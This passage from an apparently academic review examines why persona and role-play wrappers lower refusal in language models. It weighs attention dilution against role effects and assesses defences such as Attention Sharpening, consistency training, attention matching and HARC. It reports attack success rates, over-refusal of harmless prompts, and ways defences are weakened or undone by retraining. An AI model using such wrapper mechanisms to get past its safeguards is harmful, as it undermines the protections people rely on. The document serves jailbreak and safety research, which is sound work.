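Zhong and Li emphasise a higher figure for Llama, 96.8%, from removing the direction at layer 20. But they had added the vector at that same layer, so removing it there mostly cancels the intervention. The result at layer 22 is more informative because two more layers had processed the added vector, and removing it still restored most refusals.

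Although the refusal rate fell to 1.6%, 56.2% of Llama's responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Zhong and Li describe such outputs as typically incoherent or off-topic.

Whether this direction represents a persona is also debatable. Some of the instructions used to find it explicitly told the model to answer or to refuse, so it may represent an order to answer more than an identity. It is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't simply that direction reversed. It is also nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, with similarities of 0.10 and 0.13. A model's willingness to answer and how closely it keeps to the default assistant persona therefore seem largely separate, and a role-play wrapper could change either one.

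Zhong and Li conclude that a persona blocks refusal late in the model, after the refusal signal has formed. Part of their evidence is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not bring refusals back, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%. However, the persona vector was added at layer 20 and can't affect earlier layers, so the design guarantees a late effect. Chowdhury and colleagues examined a role-play wrapper in the same model and found the influential components in layers 10 to 15. The runs with the refusal direction added at layer 14 also look faulty. Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of the responses unsafe, but GPT-4o gave them an average score of 0.01 for harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3.

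Actual role-play wrappers may not push against refusal at all. Bosco and Srinivasan measured the direction in which such a wrapper moves the states of harmful prompts. This direction pointed mostly away from refusal in three models without standard attention, but towards refusal in the residual stream of two transformers, with cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.82. A role that lowered refusal in those transformers would have to do so without directly reversing the refusal signal. Bosco and Srinivasan also describe a role acting after the prompt has ended. The model may begin with a refusal, then pick up the persona again from the context as it writes and return to the harmful answer.

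### Changing refusal with attention held fixed

Adding a vector to a model's states adds no tokens to the prompt, so it doesn't dilute attention. It could still redirect attention, because later heads compute their scores from the altered states. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) changed refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B by adding or subtracting a vector. They then repeated the edit while forcing every head to keep the attention scores it had without the edit. The edit lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average, so redirected attention was not the main cause of the change in refusal in these experiments.

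The weights $A_{ij}$ in the formula for a head's output stayed the same, and only the content $W_{OV}\mathbf{x}_j$ changed. Cheng and colleagues also traced which connections between components carried the effect. Most of the strongest connections led into the values that heads copy, the MLPs or the model's final output step, and almost none led into the queries or keys, which determine where a head attends.

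A model can therefore stop refusing without any change in where its heads attend. The experiment does not show whether wrappers have this effect, because its vectors came from refusal itself, not from a role. The researchers also added the vectors at every position, including the request's own tokens, and text placed after a request cannot change the activations at those tokens.

### The same text under different tasks

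A task can affect refusal as much as a role. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) placed texts inside twelve "task frames", which are short instructions such as translating or continuing a passage, and recorded when Llama-3.1-8B refused. Six of the frames had 186 benign prompts each. The table shows how many refusals the researchers counted as errors and how many as correct.

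| Task | Mistaken refusals (of 186) | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | 1 | 1 |
| Label parts of speech | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffle the letters | 3 | 5 |
| Continue the text | 11 | 56 |
| Draft a message from it | 12 | 59 |
| Reply to it in conversation | 17 | 63 |

The model refused between 2 and 8 times when asked to label or rearrange the text, and between 67 and 80 times when asked to write something new. The instructions are about a sentence long, so differences in dilution should be small. Maskey and colleagues did not measure attention, and some of the frames might have redirected it, but the simpler explanation is that refusal depended on what the model had to produce. Labelling the nouns and verbs in a threatening message doesn't create more threatening text, as continuing the message would.

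The model did not draw this distinction reliably. On other sets of texts, it wrongly refused 27.7% of requests to classify a passage as positive, negative or neutral, and 36.7% of requests to translate one.

Maskey and colleagues examined the model's states at the final token of each prompt. The states grouped most clearly by task at layer 12, where the separation score was 0.45 (1 would mean perfectly separate groups). Within a task, the score for separating refused from answered prompts peaked at 0.17. Prompts that the model wrongly refused lay among others with the same task rather than near the harmful requests it refused. The grouping may partly reflect wording, because every prompt in a frame uses the same instruction. But Chowdhury and colleagues also found heads at layer 12 that contribute to the effect of a role-play wrapper's closing block, which contains its task and rules. The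 two results may concern the same process, though nobody has tested this.

The task also changed which edits worked. Removing the general refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, but it reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. An edit tailored to each task eliminated mistaken refusals and reduced correct refusals less, from 65% to 30%. The difference between the two kinds of refusal was much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, so it may be partly specific to Llama.

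### Framing in DeflectBench

Framing also had a large effect in experiments on newer, larger models. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to use a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument, in response to each of 80 claims. The prompts used seven framings. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, almost never refused. The table shows refusal rates for the other two under the four framings that named the fallacy.

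| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Debate coach making examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |

Refusal varied far less with the claim than with the framing. Averaged over models and framings, it ranged from 19.3% for one claim to 30.3% for another, a spread of 11 percentage points compared with almost 100 between framings. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because two of the four models hardly ever refused, and the spread in the other two was roughly 22 points. Any harm also lay in the request for a fallacy rather than in the claims, which included the winner of a football tournament. Refusal varied by more than 80 points with the type of fallacy. DeflectBench shows that refusal depends on the purpose and form of a request, but it doesn't show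 that models ignore harmful content.

The attention explanation accounts for the increases in refusal less easily than the decreases. Every framing adds text, and text that draws attention away from the request should make refusal less likely. Yet saying that the request was for a political campaign raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate from about a third to 100%. Mentioning a campaign doesn't add harmful words that could trigger refusal directly, as a statement of intent to manipulate does, so its effect must come from how the model interprets the request in that setting. Kanke notes that the framings differ in role, output format and stated intent all at once, so the results cannot show which of these mattered.

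### When lower refusal is not an error

Some framings reduce refusal because they make a request legitimate. A debate coach has good reason to show students what a personal attack looks like. Under that framing, the share of responses that named the fallacy they contained ranged from 89.2% to 99.1% across models. Naming the fallacy makes a response more useful for teaching and less useful for deception. Translation and analysis of offensive text are also ordinary work. A model that refused equally often under every framing would be wrong in many of these cases.

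A model usually can't check what a user says about their purpose. A framing that would justify an answer if true can also be a pretext, and some answers are dangerous whatever the reason for the request. Researchers therefore need to judge the answers as well as count refusals. If a wrapper led a model to give a harmless, clearly labelled example instead of refusing, the refusal rate and the refusal signal would both fall without any harmful compliance.

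### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* looks for competing objectives in individual attention heads. It studies a jailbreak that leads a model to continue a text when it should be answering a request. The researchers identified the heads that most influenced the outcome in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then set each one's output to zero. They called a head a *safety head* if this made the attack succeed more often, and a *continuation head* if it made the attack succeed less often. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B on three sets of harmful requests.

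| Heads removed | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads (average of three groups) | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The direction of these changes isn't independent evidence, because the researchers sorted the heads by the same test. The size of the changes is more informative, especially compared with the random heads, which made almost no difference. Amplifying the heads had larger effects. Raising three safety heads to five times their normal strength cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 16%, while raising three continuation heads by the same factor increased it to 92%.

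The two kinds of head have opposite effects, as competing objectives would suggest. But the model may not always read the request correctly. When asked whether AdvBench requests were harmful, Llama-2-7B answered yes for 89.0% of them, but for only 51.5% after the researchers removed its safety heads. Those heads therefore help the model recognise harm as well as refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the safety heads left recognition at 97.1%, which suggests that they mainly control refusal in that model. Amplifying them fivefold lowered recognition to 44.6%, perhaps because the model began refusing to answer the question.

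The experiment changed how strongly heads contribute but not where they attend, so it doesn't show whether continuation heads prevail by directing attention to different text or by copying different content. It also did not include role-play. A closing block that sets the answer's format could plausibly activate the same continuation heads, but this is untested.

### A question and its answer

Changing only a few tokens is a useful test because it leaves little room for dilution. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared three versions of a harmful claim: a statement, a question, and a question followed by an affirmative answer. The last version endorses the claim just as the statement does. These edits change how the model interprets the claim while keeping nearly all the words, though they are not wrappers in the usual sense.

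On 108 matched sets, the language model Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. Restoring the endorsement brought back only about half of the lost refusals. In 13 of the sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. Its responses to the affirmed questions there preserved and endorsed the original claim, so it had understood the whole message.

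Xu and colleagues then looked for the differences that remained inside the model. At layer 52 of 64, they subtracted the states for the affirmed question from those for the statement, over the last 21 tokens of the prompt. Adding this difference to the states for the affirmed question restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. That is unsurprising, since the edit replaces the states with those from a prompt the model had refused. They therefore split the difference into a part along the direction in which questioning had moved the states and a remainder. The part along that direction restored refusal in 11 cases, while the remainder and random directions restored it in none.

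When the researchers also removed the portion of this effective part that lay along the refusal direction, the remainder worked in only one case. In a larger sample, turning a statement into a question lowered the refusal signal in 99 of 105 cases. The affirmation recovered only 63% of the average loss, even though the model's understanding of the message had returned.

This fits the explanation that a message's form affects refusal separately from its meaning. Dilution is an unlikely cause, because turning a statement into a question adds almost no text yet caused the largest fall in refusal. The researchers didn't record attention, though, so a question mark or an affirmation might still have redirected a few important attention heads. The 13 cases are also a selected group in one model. A fixed correction built from those cases restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases and caused 2 new refusals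 among 26 benign prompts, so the remaining difference is at least partly the same across messages. Xu and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to treat a sincere question differently from an assertion. The mistake is failing to adjust once the message as a whole endorses the claim.

### Where the two explanations differ and overlap

The role explanation leads to predictions that the attention explanation does not. If two wrappers leave the request with the same share of attention, refusal should still depend on the job they give the model, and a strict enough role should raise it. Restoring the request's lost attention should not restore refusal while the model remains in the role. Removing the role from the model's states should restore refusal, even with every attention weight held fixed. The role should also keep affecting the answer after the model starts writing.

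The attention explanation predicts the opposite in two of these cases. Restoring attention to the request should restore refusal even in full role-play, and neutral text that takes as much attention from the request as a persona does should lower refusal about as much.

The two explanations are compatible if a role works by changing what heads attend to. The score a head gives a token depends partly on the state at the position it attends from. Once the state at an assistant-start token includes information about a role, heads in later layers at that position may give the harmful words lower scores. The role would then lower refusal by reducing attention to the request.

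A role described in a wrapper can also reach the assistant-start tokens only through attention, but that attention need not be taken from the request. For example, a head might place 70% of its attention on the first token, 20% on the request and 10% on the template. If it moves 10 points from the first token to the role, the request still gets 20%. An increase in attention to the wrapper is therefore not evidence that the request has lost influence.

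Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that models drift out of an assigned persona over a conversation as they attend less to the instructions that set it. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen 3 32B began as a broker of inside information, moved back towards the default assistant after several ordinary requests for explanations, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. If a long wrapper reduces attention to its own persona as well as to the request, adding text will not always reduce refusal.

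Most of these experiments used models that answer without reasoning first. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in reasoning models, refusal depends on both the internal states and the written reasoning. When the researchers gave a model compliant reasoning produced under an earlier edit, that reasoning influenced its answer even without the edit. A role could therefore also lower refusal in such models by changing the reasoning they write, and the studies of single prompts and directions would not detect this effect.

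## What do defences that restore attention or consistency show?

If wrappers work by drawing attention away from the request, returning that attention should bring refusals back. Researchers have built two defences around attention and several others around different ideas, and many of them make jailbreaks less successful. But a defence can work for reasons unrelated to the idea behind it, so the success of an attention-based defence doesn't prove that lost attention caused the jailbreaks.

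One such reason is a general increase in caution. Chua and colleagues tested the defence RepBend, which trains a model to change its internal states for unsafe prompts. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on their 0-to-1 measure of harmful answers from 0.632 to 0.019, but the model then refused every prompt in two sets of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything resists jailbreaks however they work, so we can't infer the mechanism from this result.

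A defence can also garble the attack's instructions so that the model no longer follows them, or compensate for a fault without repairing it, for example by adding a strong refusal signal. A defence supports the attention explanation only if it raises attention to the request and refusals return as a result. A failed defence can be more informative, because if attention to the request returns and the model still answers, lost attention can't be the whole explanation.

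### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues first tested two existing defences. Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. At stronger settings, both made optimised suffixes less successful and raised the request's attention rate. But both defences damage the suffix, which would reduce its effect on attention and on refusal whether or not one causes the other.

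Their own defence, Attention Sharpening, acts on attention directly. It divides each token's score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, but only for tokens in the prompt:

$$
A'_{nj}=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in\text{prompt}}A_{ni}\Bigr)\,\frac{e^{s_{nj}/T}}{\sum_{i\in\text{prompt}}e^{s_{ni}/T}} .
$$

The first factor keeps the total attention on the prompt the same. The second increases the differences in attention between the prompt's tokens, so a head concentrates on the tokens it already attended to most.

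Suppose a request has 20 tokens, its wrapper has 180, and an attention head scores each request token 1 higher than each wrapper token. The request then gets 23% of the attention. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 increases the difference in scores to 2.5 and raises the request's share to 58%. If the head instead scores each wrapper token 1 higher, the same change lowers the request's share from 3.9% to 0.9%. If all the scores are equal, the share stays the same. Sharpening attention in this way can therefore counteract dilution in heads that favour the request, but it makes redirection worse in heads that favour the wrapper.

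Sharpening attention may also strengthen attention sinks. If the temperature applies to the first token too, a head that gives that token 80% of its attention and divides the rest equally would give it more than 99.9% at a temperature of 0.4. Such a head would contribute almost nothing, so sharpening could have partly the same effect as ablating the head.

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on 100 harmful requests, using four kinds of jailbreak prompts, including some in ordinary language. The win rate in the table is the percentage of 805 ordinary instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

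| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, sharpened | Win rate, undefended | Win rate, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 79.50 | 78.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 79.13 | 75.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 86.83 | 84.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.28 | 87.14 | 84.41 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.51 | 83.15 | 80.72 |

The undefended rate is 1.00 because the team used only prompts that had already succeeded. The models' output is partly random, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The team also picked a temperature for each model that balanced safety and quality well, which may make the results look better than they should. Token Highlighter, which does not alter the attention calculation, did slightly better on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 0.48 and a win rate of 82.91.

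In a further test that avoids the problem with the baseline, Hu and colleagues ran a new suffix search against each defended model, so that the attack could adapt to the defence. Average attack success was 0.42 without sharpening, 0.34 at a temperature of 0.4 and 0.23 at 0.2. The weaker models benefited most. At the lowest temperature, attack success fell from 0.63 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.11 to 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already resisted most attacks.

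Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for why sharpening works. If attention concentrates on the request, the model may detect the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the wrapper, the model may miss the user's intent and give an answer that is harmless because it is off topic. Both outcomes lower attack success, because the classifier checked only whether answers were unsafe. But the second does not support the attention explanation, since the defence would then work by drawing even more attention away from the request.

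This second possibility also points to a gap in the attention explanation. A model has to read a request to answer it as well as to refuse it, so a wrapper that removed all attention from the request would not produce a useful harmful answer. For the explanation to work, the wrapper must reduce attention to the request in the heads that support refusal while other heads still pass on what the user asked for. Hu and colleagues did not report the attention rate under sharpening or how many of the failed attacks ended in a refusal, so their results can't show which of the two explanations is right. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, and a small drop in win rate on ordinary instructions could hide an increase in refusals of those that sound dangerous.

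### Training a model to treat plain and wrapped prompts alike

*Consistency training* trains a model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it does to the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks and to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. For the jailbreak training data, they kept harmful requests that a model refused when plain but answered when wrapped, which gave 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

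They compared two forms of this training. *Output matching* has the model refuse the plain request, then trains it to give that same refusal to the wrapped one. *Residual-stream matching* trains the model's internal states instead, using the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}=\operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\ell}\;\bigl\lVert \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{t}(\text{wrapped})-\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{t}(\text{plain})\bigr\rVert^{2},
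$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{t}$ is the state at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ and the plain states come from the original model. The average covers only the tokens with which both prompts end. If a wrapper has a closing block, this shared ending may be little more than the chat template.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether restoring the plain states would change behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and replaced the model's states with those from the plain question. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49% without the replacement. Replacing the states in only one layer raised the rate from 49% to 65%.

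The table shows the jailbreak results for two of the five models. The last two columns cover harmless prompts that look harmful. The WildJailbreak prompts also resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
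| Gemini 2.5 Flash, residual-stream matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, residual-stream matching | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output matching | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Output matching was far more effective, but it lowered Gemini's answer rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts by 25 percentage points. This limits what the result can show about the mechanism, because all the wrapped training examples contained harmful requests. A model could therefore do well by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, without learning to ignore the wrapper. Gemini seems to have done this to some extent and Gemma 3 27B much less, although the harmless test sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues did not try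 to limit these refusals, and expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce them.

The two forms of training also had different effects on the model's internal states. In a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the states for wrapped prompts further from those for plain prompts, even as the model became less sycophantic. A model can therefore learn to respond to a wrapped prompt as if it were plain without processing it in the same way. If this also holds for jailbreaks, restored refusals would not show that training had undone the wrapper's internal effects.

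In all these runs, the researchers adjusted only the weights of the attention blocks. Those weights determine what heads copy as well as where they attend, so adjusting only them does not make the results evidence for the attention explanation.

### Matching the attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues added two more forms of consistency training. *MLP matching* makes the activity inside each MLP similar for plain and wrapped prompts. *Attention matching*, the more direct counterpart to the attention explanation, uses the loss

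$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,h,\,t}\;\mathrm{JSD}\!\left(A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{plain}}\,\big\|\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,\text{wrapped}}\right).
$$

Here $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t}$ is the attention distribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ from token $t$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they don't overlap.

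The published formula doesn't specify how the loss treats attention to the wrapper's tokens, which have no counterpart in the plain prompt. Suppose a head divides its attention 60% to 40% between two words of a plain request. Inside a wrapper, it gives them 6% and 4%, and the other 90% goes to the wrapper. The loss is large if it compares the full distributions, but zero if it first rescales the weights on the shared tokens to add up to one, even though the request now receives only a tenth of the attention it had before. Only the first version would penalise the drop in attention that the attention explanation is about.

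The team trained five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and tested each on 300 prompts, 100 from each of three collections. The table shows the average attack success across the models.

| Training | ClearHarm | JailbreakBench | Held-out WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Output matching | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| MLP matching | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Attention matching | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

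The table leaves out residual-stream matching because the paper's accounts of it conflict. According to a note on the per-model results, the team did not test it on jailbreaks, but a summary table in the paper lists figures for it identical to those for output matching.

Attention matching was the only method that lowered average attack success on any collection, but its effect varied widely between models. On ClearHarm, attack success fell from 0.51 to 0.23 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.49 to 0.24 in Gemma-3-27B, but by only 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B it rose from 0.06 to 0.27, with similar increases on the other two collections. Because the results varied so much across only five models, the average improvement could easily depend on which models the team chose.

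If attention matching simply restored a model's normal treatment of a request, it should not have made Qwen3-4B refuse less, because that model had already refused nearly everything. One possible cause is overfitting to a small training set. So few attacks worked on Qwen3-4B that only 65 of 400 candidate prompts met the conditions for training, compared with 137 to 175 for the other models. General damage is less likely, since the model's average score on three ability tests barely changed. After training, all five models had ClearHarm rates between 0.23 and 0.31, compared with 0.06 to 0.51 before. This suggests that the training did something other than return each model to its own behaviour on plain requests.

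The comparison with output matching is also less favourable to attention matching than it looks, because the output-matching version was probably undertrained. Gautam and colleagues found that output matching left ClearHarm attack success in Gemma-3-27B almost unchanged, at 0.51 compared with 0.49. Irpan and colleagues used the same general method on the same model with far more training examples, and cut it from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues also do not say whether their test prompts were wrapped. If the prompts were plain, the results would reflect a general change in refusal, not resistance to wrappers.

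Gautam and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests after jailbreak training, so the improved Gemma models may also refuse more of these requests. They separately found that wrappers shift attention equally whether a model complies or refuses, which gives little reason to expect that reversing the shift would be enough to restore refusal.

### Why matching attention also changes everything else

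Gautam and colleagues examined what the training changes inside a model, but only for sycophancy, where attention matching worked much better than it did on jailbreaks. On held-out questions, attention matching reduced the average influence of misleading cues to about 2% of its original level, compared with 19% for MLP matching and 78% for output matching.

The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between the trained and original Gemma-3-4B models on the same prompts. At layer 13, the changes from attention, MLP and residual-stream matching pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.79 in the MLP outputs. The change from output matching was almost unrelated to those three. The change from ordinary fine-tuning was much less similar to the three than they were to each other, so their similarity was not just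 a by-product of training.

This similarity is likely because heads and MLPs read from and write to the same residual stream, so training one of them to behave as it does on a plain prompt will tend to make the others do the same. The design also contributes, because attention matching and MLP matching both adjusted only the attention projections. MLP matching could therefore succeed only by changing the input the MLPs received from the heads.

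Two interventions confirm that the training methods affect the answer through the residual stream. When the researchers added a method's typical change to the original model and then cancelled its effect on the residual stream at a single later layer, almost all of the effect on the answer disappeared, even for output matching. Copying a single state at layer 26 from the model trained with residual-stream matching into the original model recovered 78% of the improvement on questions where the original had accepted the user's wrong answer and the trained models had not.

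A successful attention-matching defence therefore can't show that attention is the cause. The model may improve because its heads attend to the right words again, because they copy different content from the same words, or because of later changes that both of these produce. The wrapper could still disturb attention first and thereby cause the other changes, but the results would be the same if it changed the residual stream first. The similarity also may not extend to jailbreaks, where attention matching and MLP matching had different effects.

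### Linking harm to refusal

Chua and colleagues, who propose a defence called HARC, explain successful attacks differently. They argue that in attacks such as persona prompts, the model recognises harm but does not refuse, and that in some other attacks it fails to recognise the harm. They therefore train the model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, so that recognising harm reliably leads to refusal. They did not measure attention.

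The training measures how closely the model's state lines up with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction ($p_{\text{harm}}$) and with the refusal direction just after it ($p_{\text{ref}}$). For harmful prompts, it penalises either value if it falls below a margin $m$ of 0.5:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}) .
$$

If a prompt has values of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value. A similar loss covers the first 32 tokens of the response, so a model that fails to detect harm in the prompt might still stop once it starts writing harmful text. Training also includes ordinary refusal examples and a term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's.

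The table shows results before and after HARC. The attack score is a judge's rating of each answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged across four jailbreak methods, so it is not a percentage of successful attacks.

| Model | Attack score | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless CoCoNot prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
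| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

In the smaller models, HARC made jailbreaks much less effective with little or no increase in refusals of harmless prompts, which rules out general caution as the explanation for those models. Refusals of harmless prompts rose more in the larger models, particularly Qwen2.5-72B, which refused more than five times as many harmless CoCoNot prompts as before. On a jailbreak that nests the request in fiction, the closest of the four to a role-play wrapper, the attack score fell to 0.013 or less in every model. The team did not report attack scores for the persona prompts that best fit its diagnosis.

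Much of the improvement did not depend on the coupling. On three of the attacks, training on refusals while preserving harmless answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling lowered it to 0.120. Training without the coupling accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen2.5-7B. The coupling loss adds two separate penalties, which strengthen both signals on harmful prompts but do not make one depend on the other. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the models originally failed because the two signals had become disconnected.

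HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, where the score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues expected this because these prompts activate neither direction, which gives the training little to strengthen. But ordinary refusal training also failed on them, so the cause may instead be that the training data contained no similar prompts. The team did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC. Someone able to retrain the model could undo the defence with about 160 harmful examples.

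The location of the changes is another reason not to infer the wrapper's mechanism from the defence. In Llama-3.1-8B, HARC brought the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together mainly from layer 25 onwards. In the same model, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the components contributing most to a role-play wrapper's effect were in layers 10 to 15. HARC may therefore restore refusal by strengthening a late signal, whatever weakened it earlier. If the original cause was a loss of attention in the middle layers, HARC could compensate for it without returning any attention to the request.

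## Which experiments would test the attention explanation?

A defence can restore refusal without undoing the wrapper's effect, so experiments on defences can't establish why the wrapper worked. A more direct experiment would return a known amount of attention to the request, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and check whether the model refuses again. None of the studies described so far did this with wrappers. The methods for doing it come mostly from research on other questions, including a long debate about how much attention weights can explain.

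### What attention weights can explain

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words a model attends to are the words that determine its prediction. One of their classifiers judged a film review negative while attending mainly to the word "waste". When they made it attend to very different words, its prediction hardly changed. They also compared attention weights with a direct measure of each word's influence on the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement). It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix information between words before attending to them.

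That contrast matters for wrappers because transformers also mix information between tokens, so attention to a wrapper token can partly be attention to the request.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, so substituting arbitrary weights breaks the model under study. They also argued that attention weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one. To find fairer alternatives, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the alternative weights were less useful to a simpler classifier. On film reviews, that classifier scored 0.905 (F1, where 1 is perfect) with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights.

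*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The numbers therefore don't carry over to a chat model with a thousand heads, but both arguments still apply. A test of the attention explanation has to change attention and measure the outcome, and the new weights should be ones the model could have produced itself.

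Measuring attention without changing it can be uninformative, even when the measurement is precise. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. Averaged over heads, "Do not" received 0.6% of attention whether the model obeyed or failed, and the forbidden word received 1.2% when it obeyed and 1.1% when it failed.

A better measurement includes what each head copies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies from the token. In BERT, an early transformer, separator tokens received very large weights but contributed little, because larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

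Length alone isn't enough for a study of refusal, since a long vector may have nothing to do with harm. The relevant quantity is how far the copied content extends along a harmfulness or refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$, added up over the request's tokens:

$$
C_{\text{request}}=\sum_{j\in\text{request}}A_{nj}\,\frac{\langle W_{OV}\mathbf{x}_j,\mathbf{r}\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.
$$

If a head gives the request 10% of its attention and the content there has a component of 5 along $\mathbf{r}$, the request contributes 0.5. If the wrapper gets the other 90% and its content has a component of 0.1, it contributes 0.09. An experiment should report the request's contribution as well as its attention share, because a wrapper can lower either one without lowering the other.

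### Six kinds of prompt

The basic design needs six kinds of prompt. A harmful request and a closely matched benign one each appear alone, inside a wrapper and inside neutral text. The neutral text has the same number of tokens as the wrapper before and after the request. If the wrapper has a 60-token persona before the request and a 100-token closing block after it, the neutral version has 60 and 100 tokens of ordinary prose in those places. Ben-Tov and colleagues used statements such as historical facts for this purpose in their study of suffixes. Each wrapper should have several neutral counterparts, in case one passage draws unusual attention.

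Parts of this design already exist. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote matched pairs of role-play prompts, and Luo and colleagues crossed harmful and harmless requests with plain and wrapped versions. Neither study included neutral text. With it, researchers can calculate how much a wrapper changes any measurement $\mu$ specifically for harmful requests:

$$
(\mu_{\text{harmful, wrapper}}-\mu_{\text{harmful, neutral}})-(\mu_{\text{benign, wrapper}}-\mu_{\text{benign, neutral}}).
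$$

Luo and colleagues did the equivalent calculation against plain prompts. Using neutral text as the baseline would also remove the effect of length.

The experiment should separately score refusal of harmful requests, compliance with them, and refusal of benign requests, since an edit may only confuse the model or make it refuse everything.

Researchers can use the same prompts to compare attention from the assistant-start tokens to the request when the model answers and when it refuses under the same wrapper. Earlier studies left out this comparison, which requires wrappers under which the model still refuses fairly often. In the main experiment of Chowdhury and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused only about 31 of the 520 AdvBench requests in an average wrapper, which is a small group to compare with the rest.

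### Restoring the request's share

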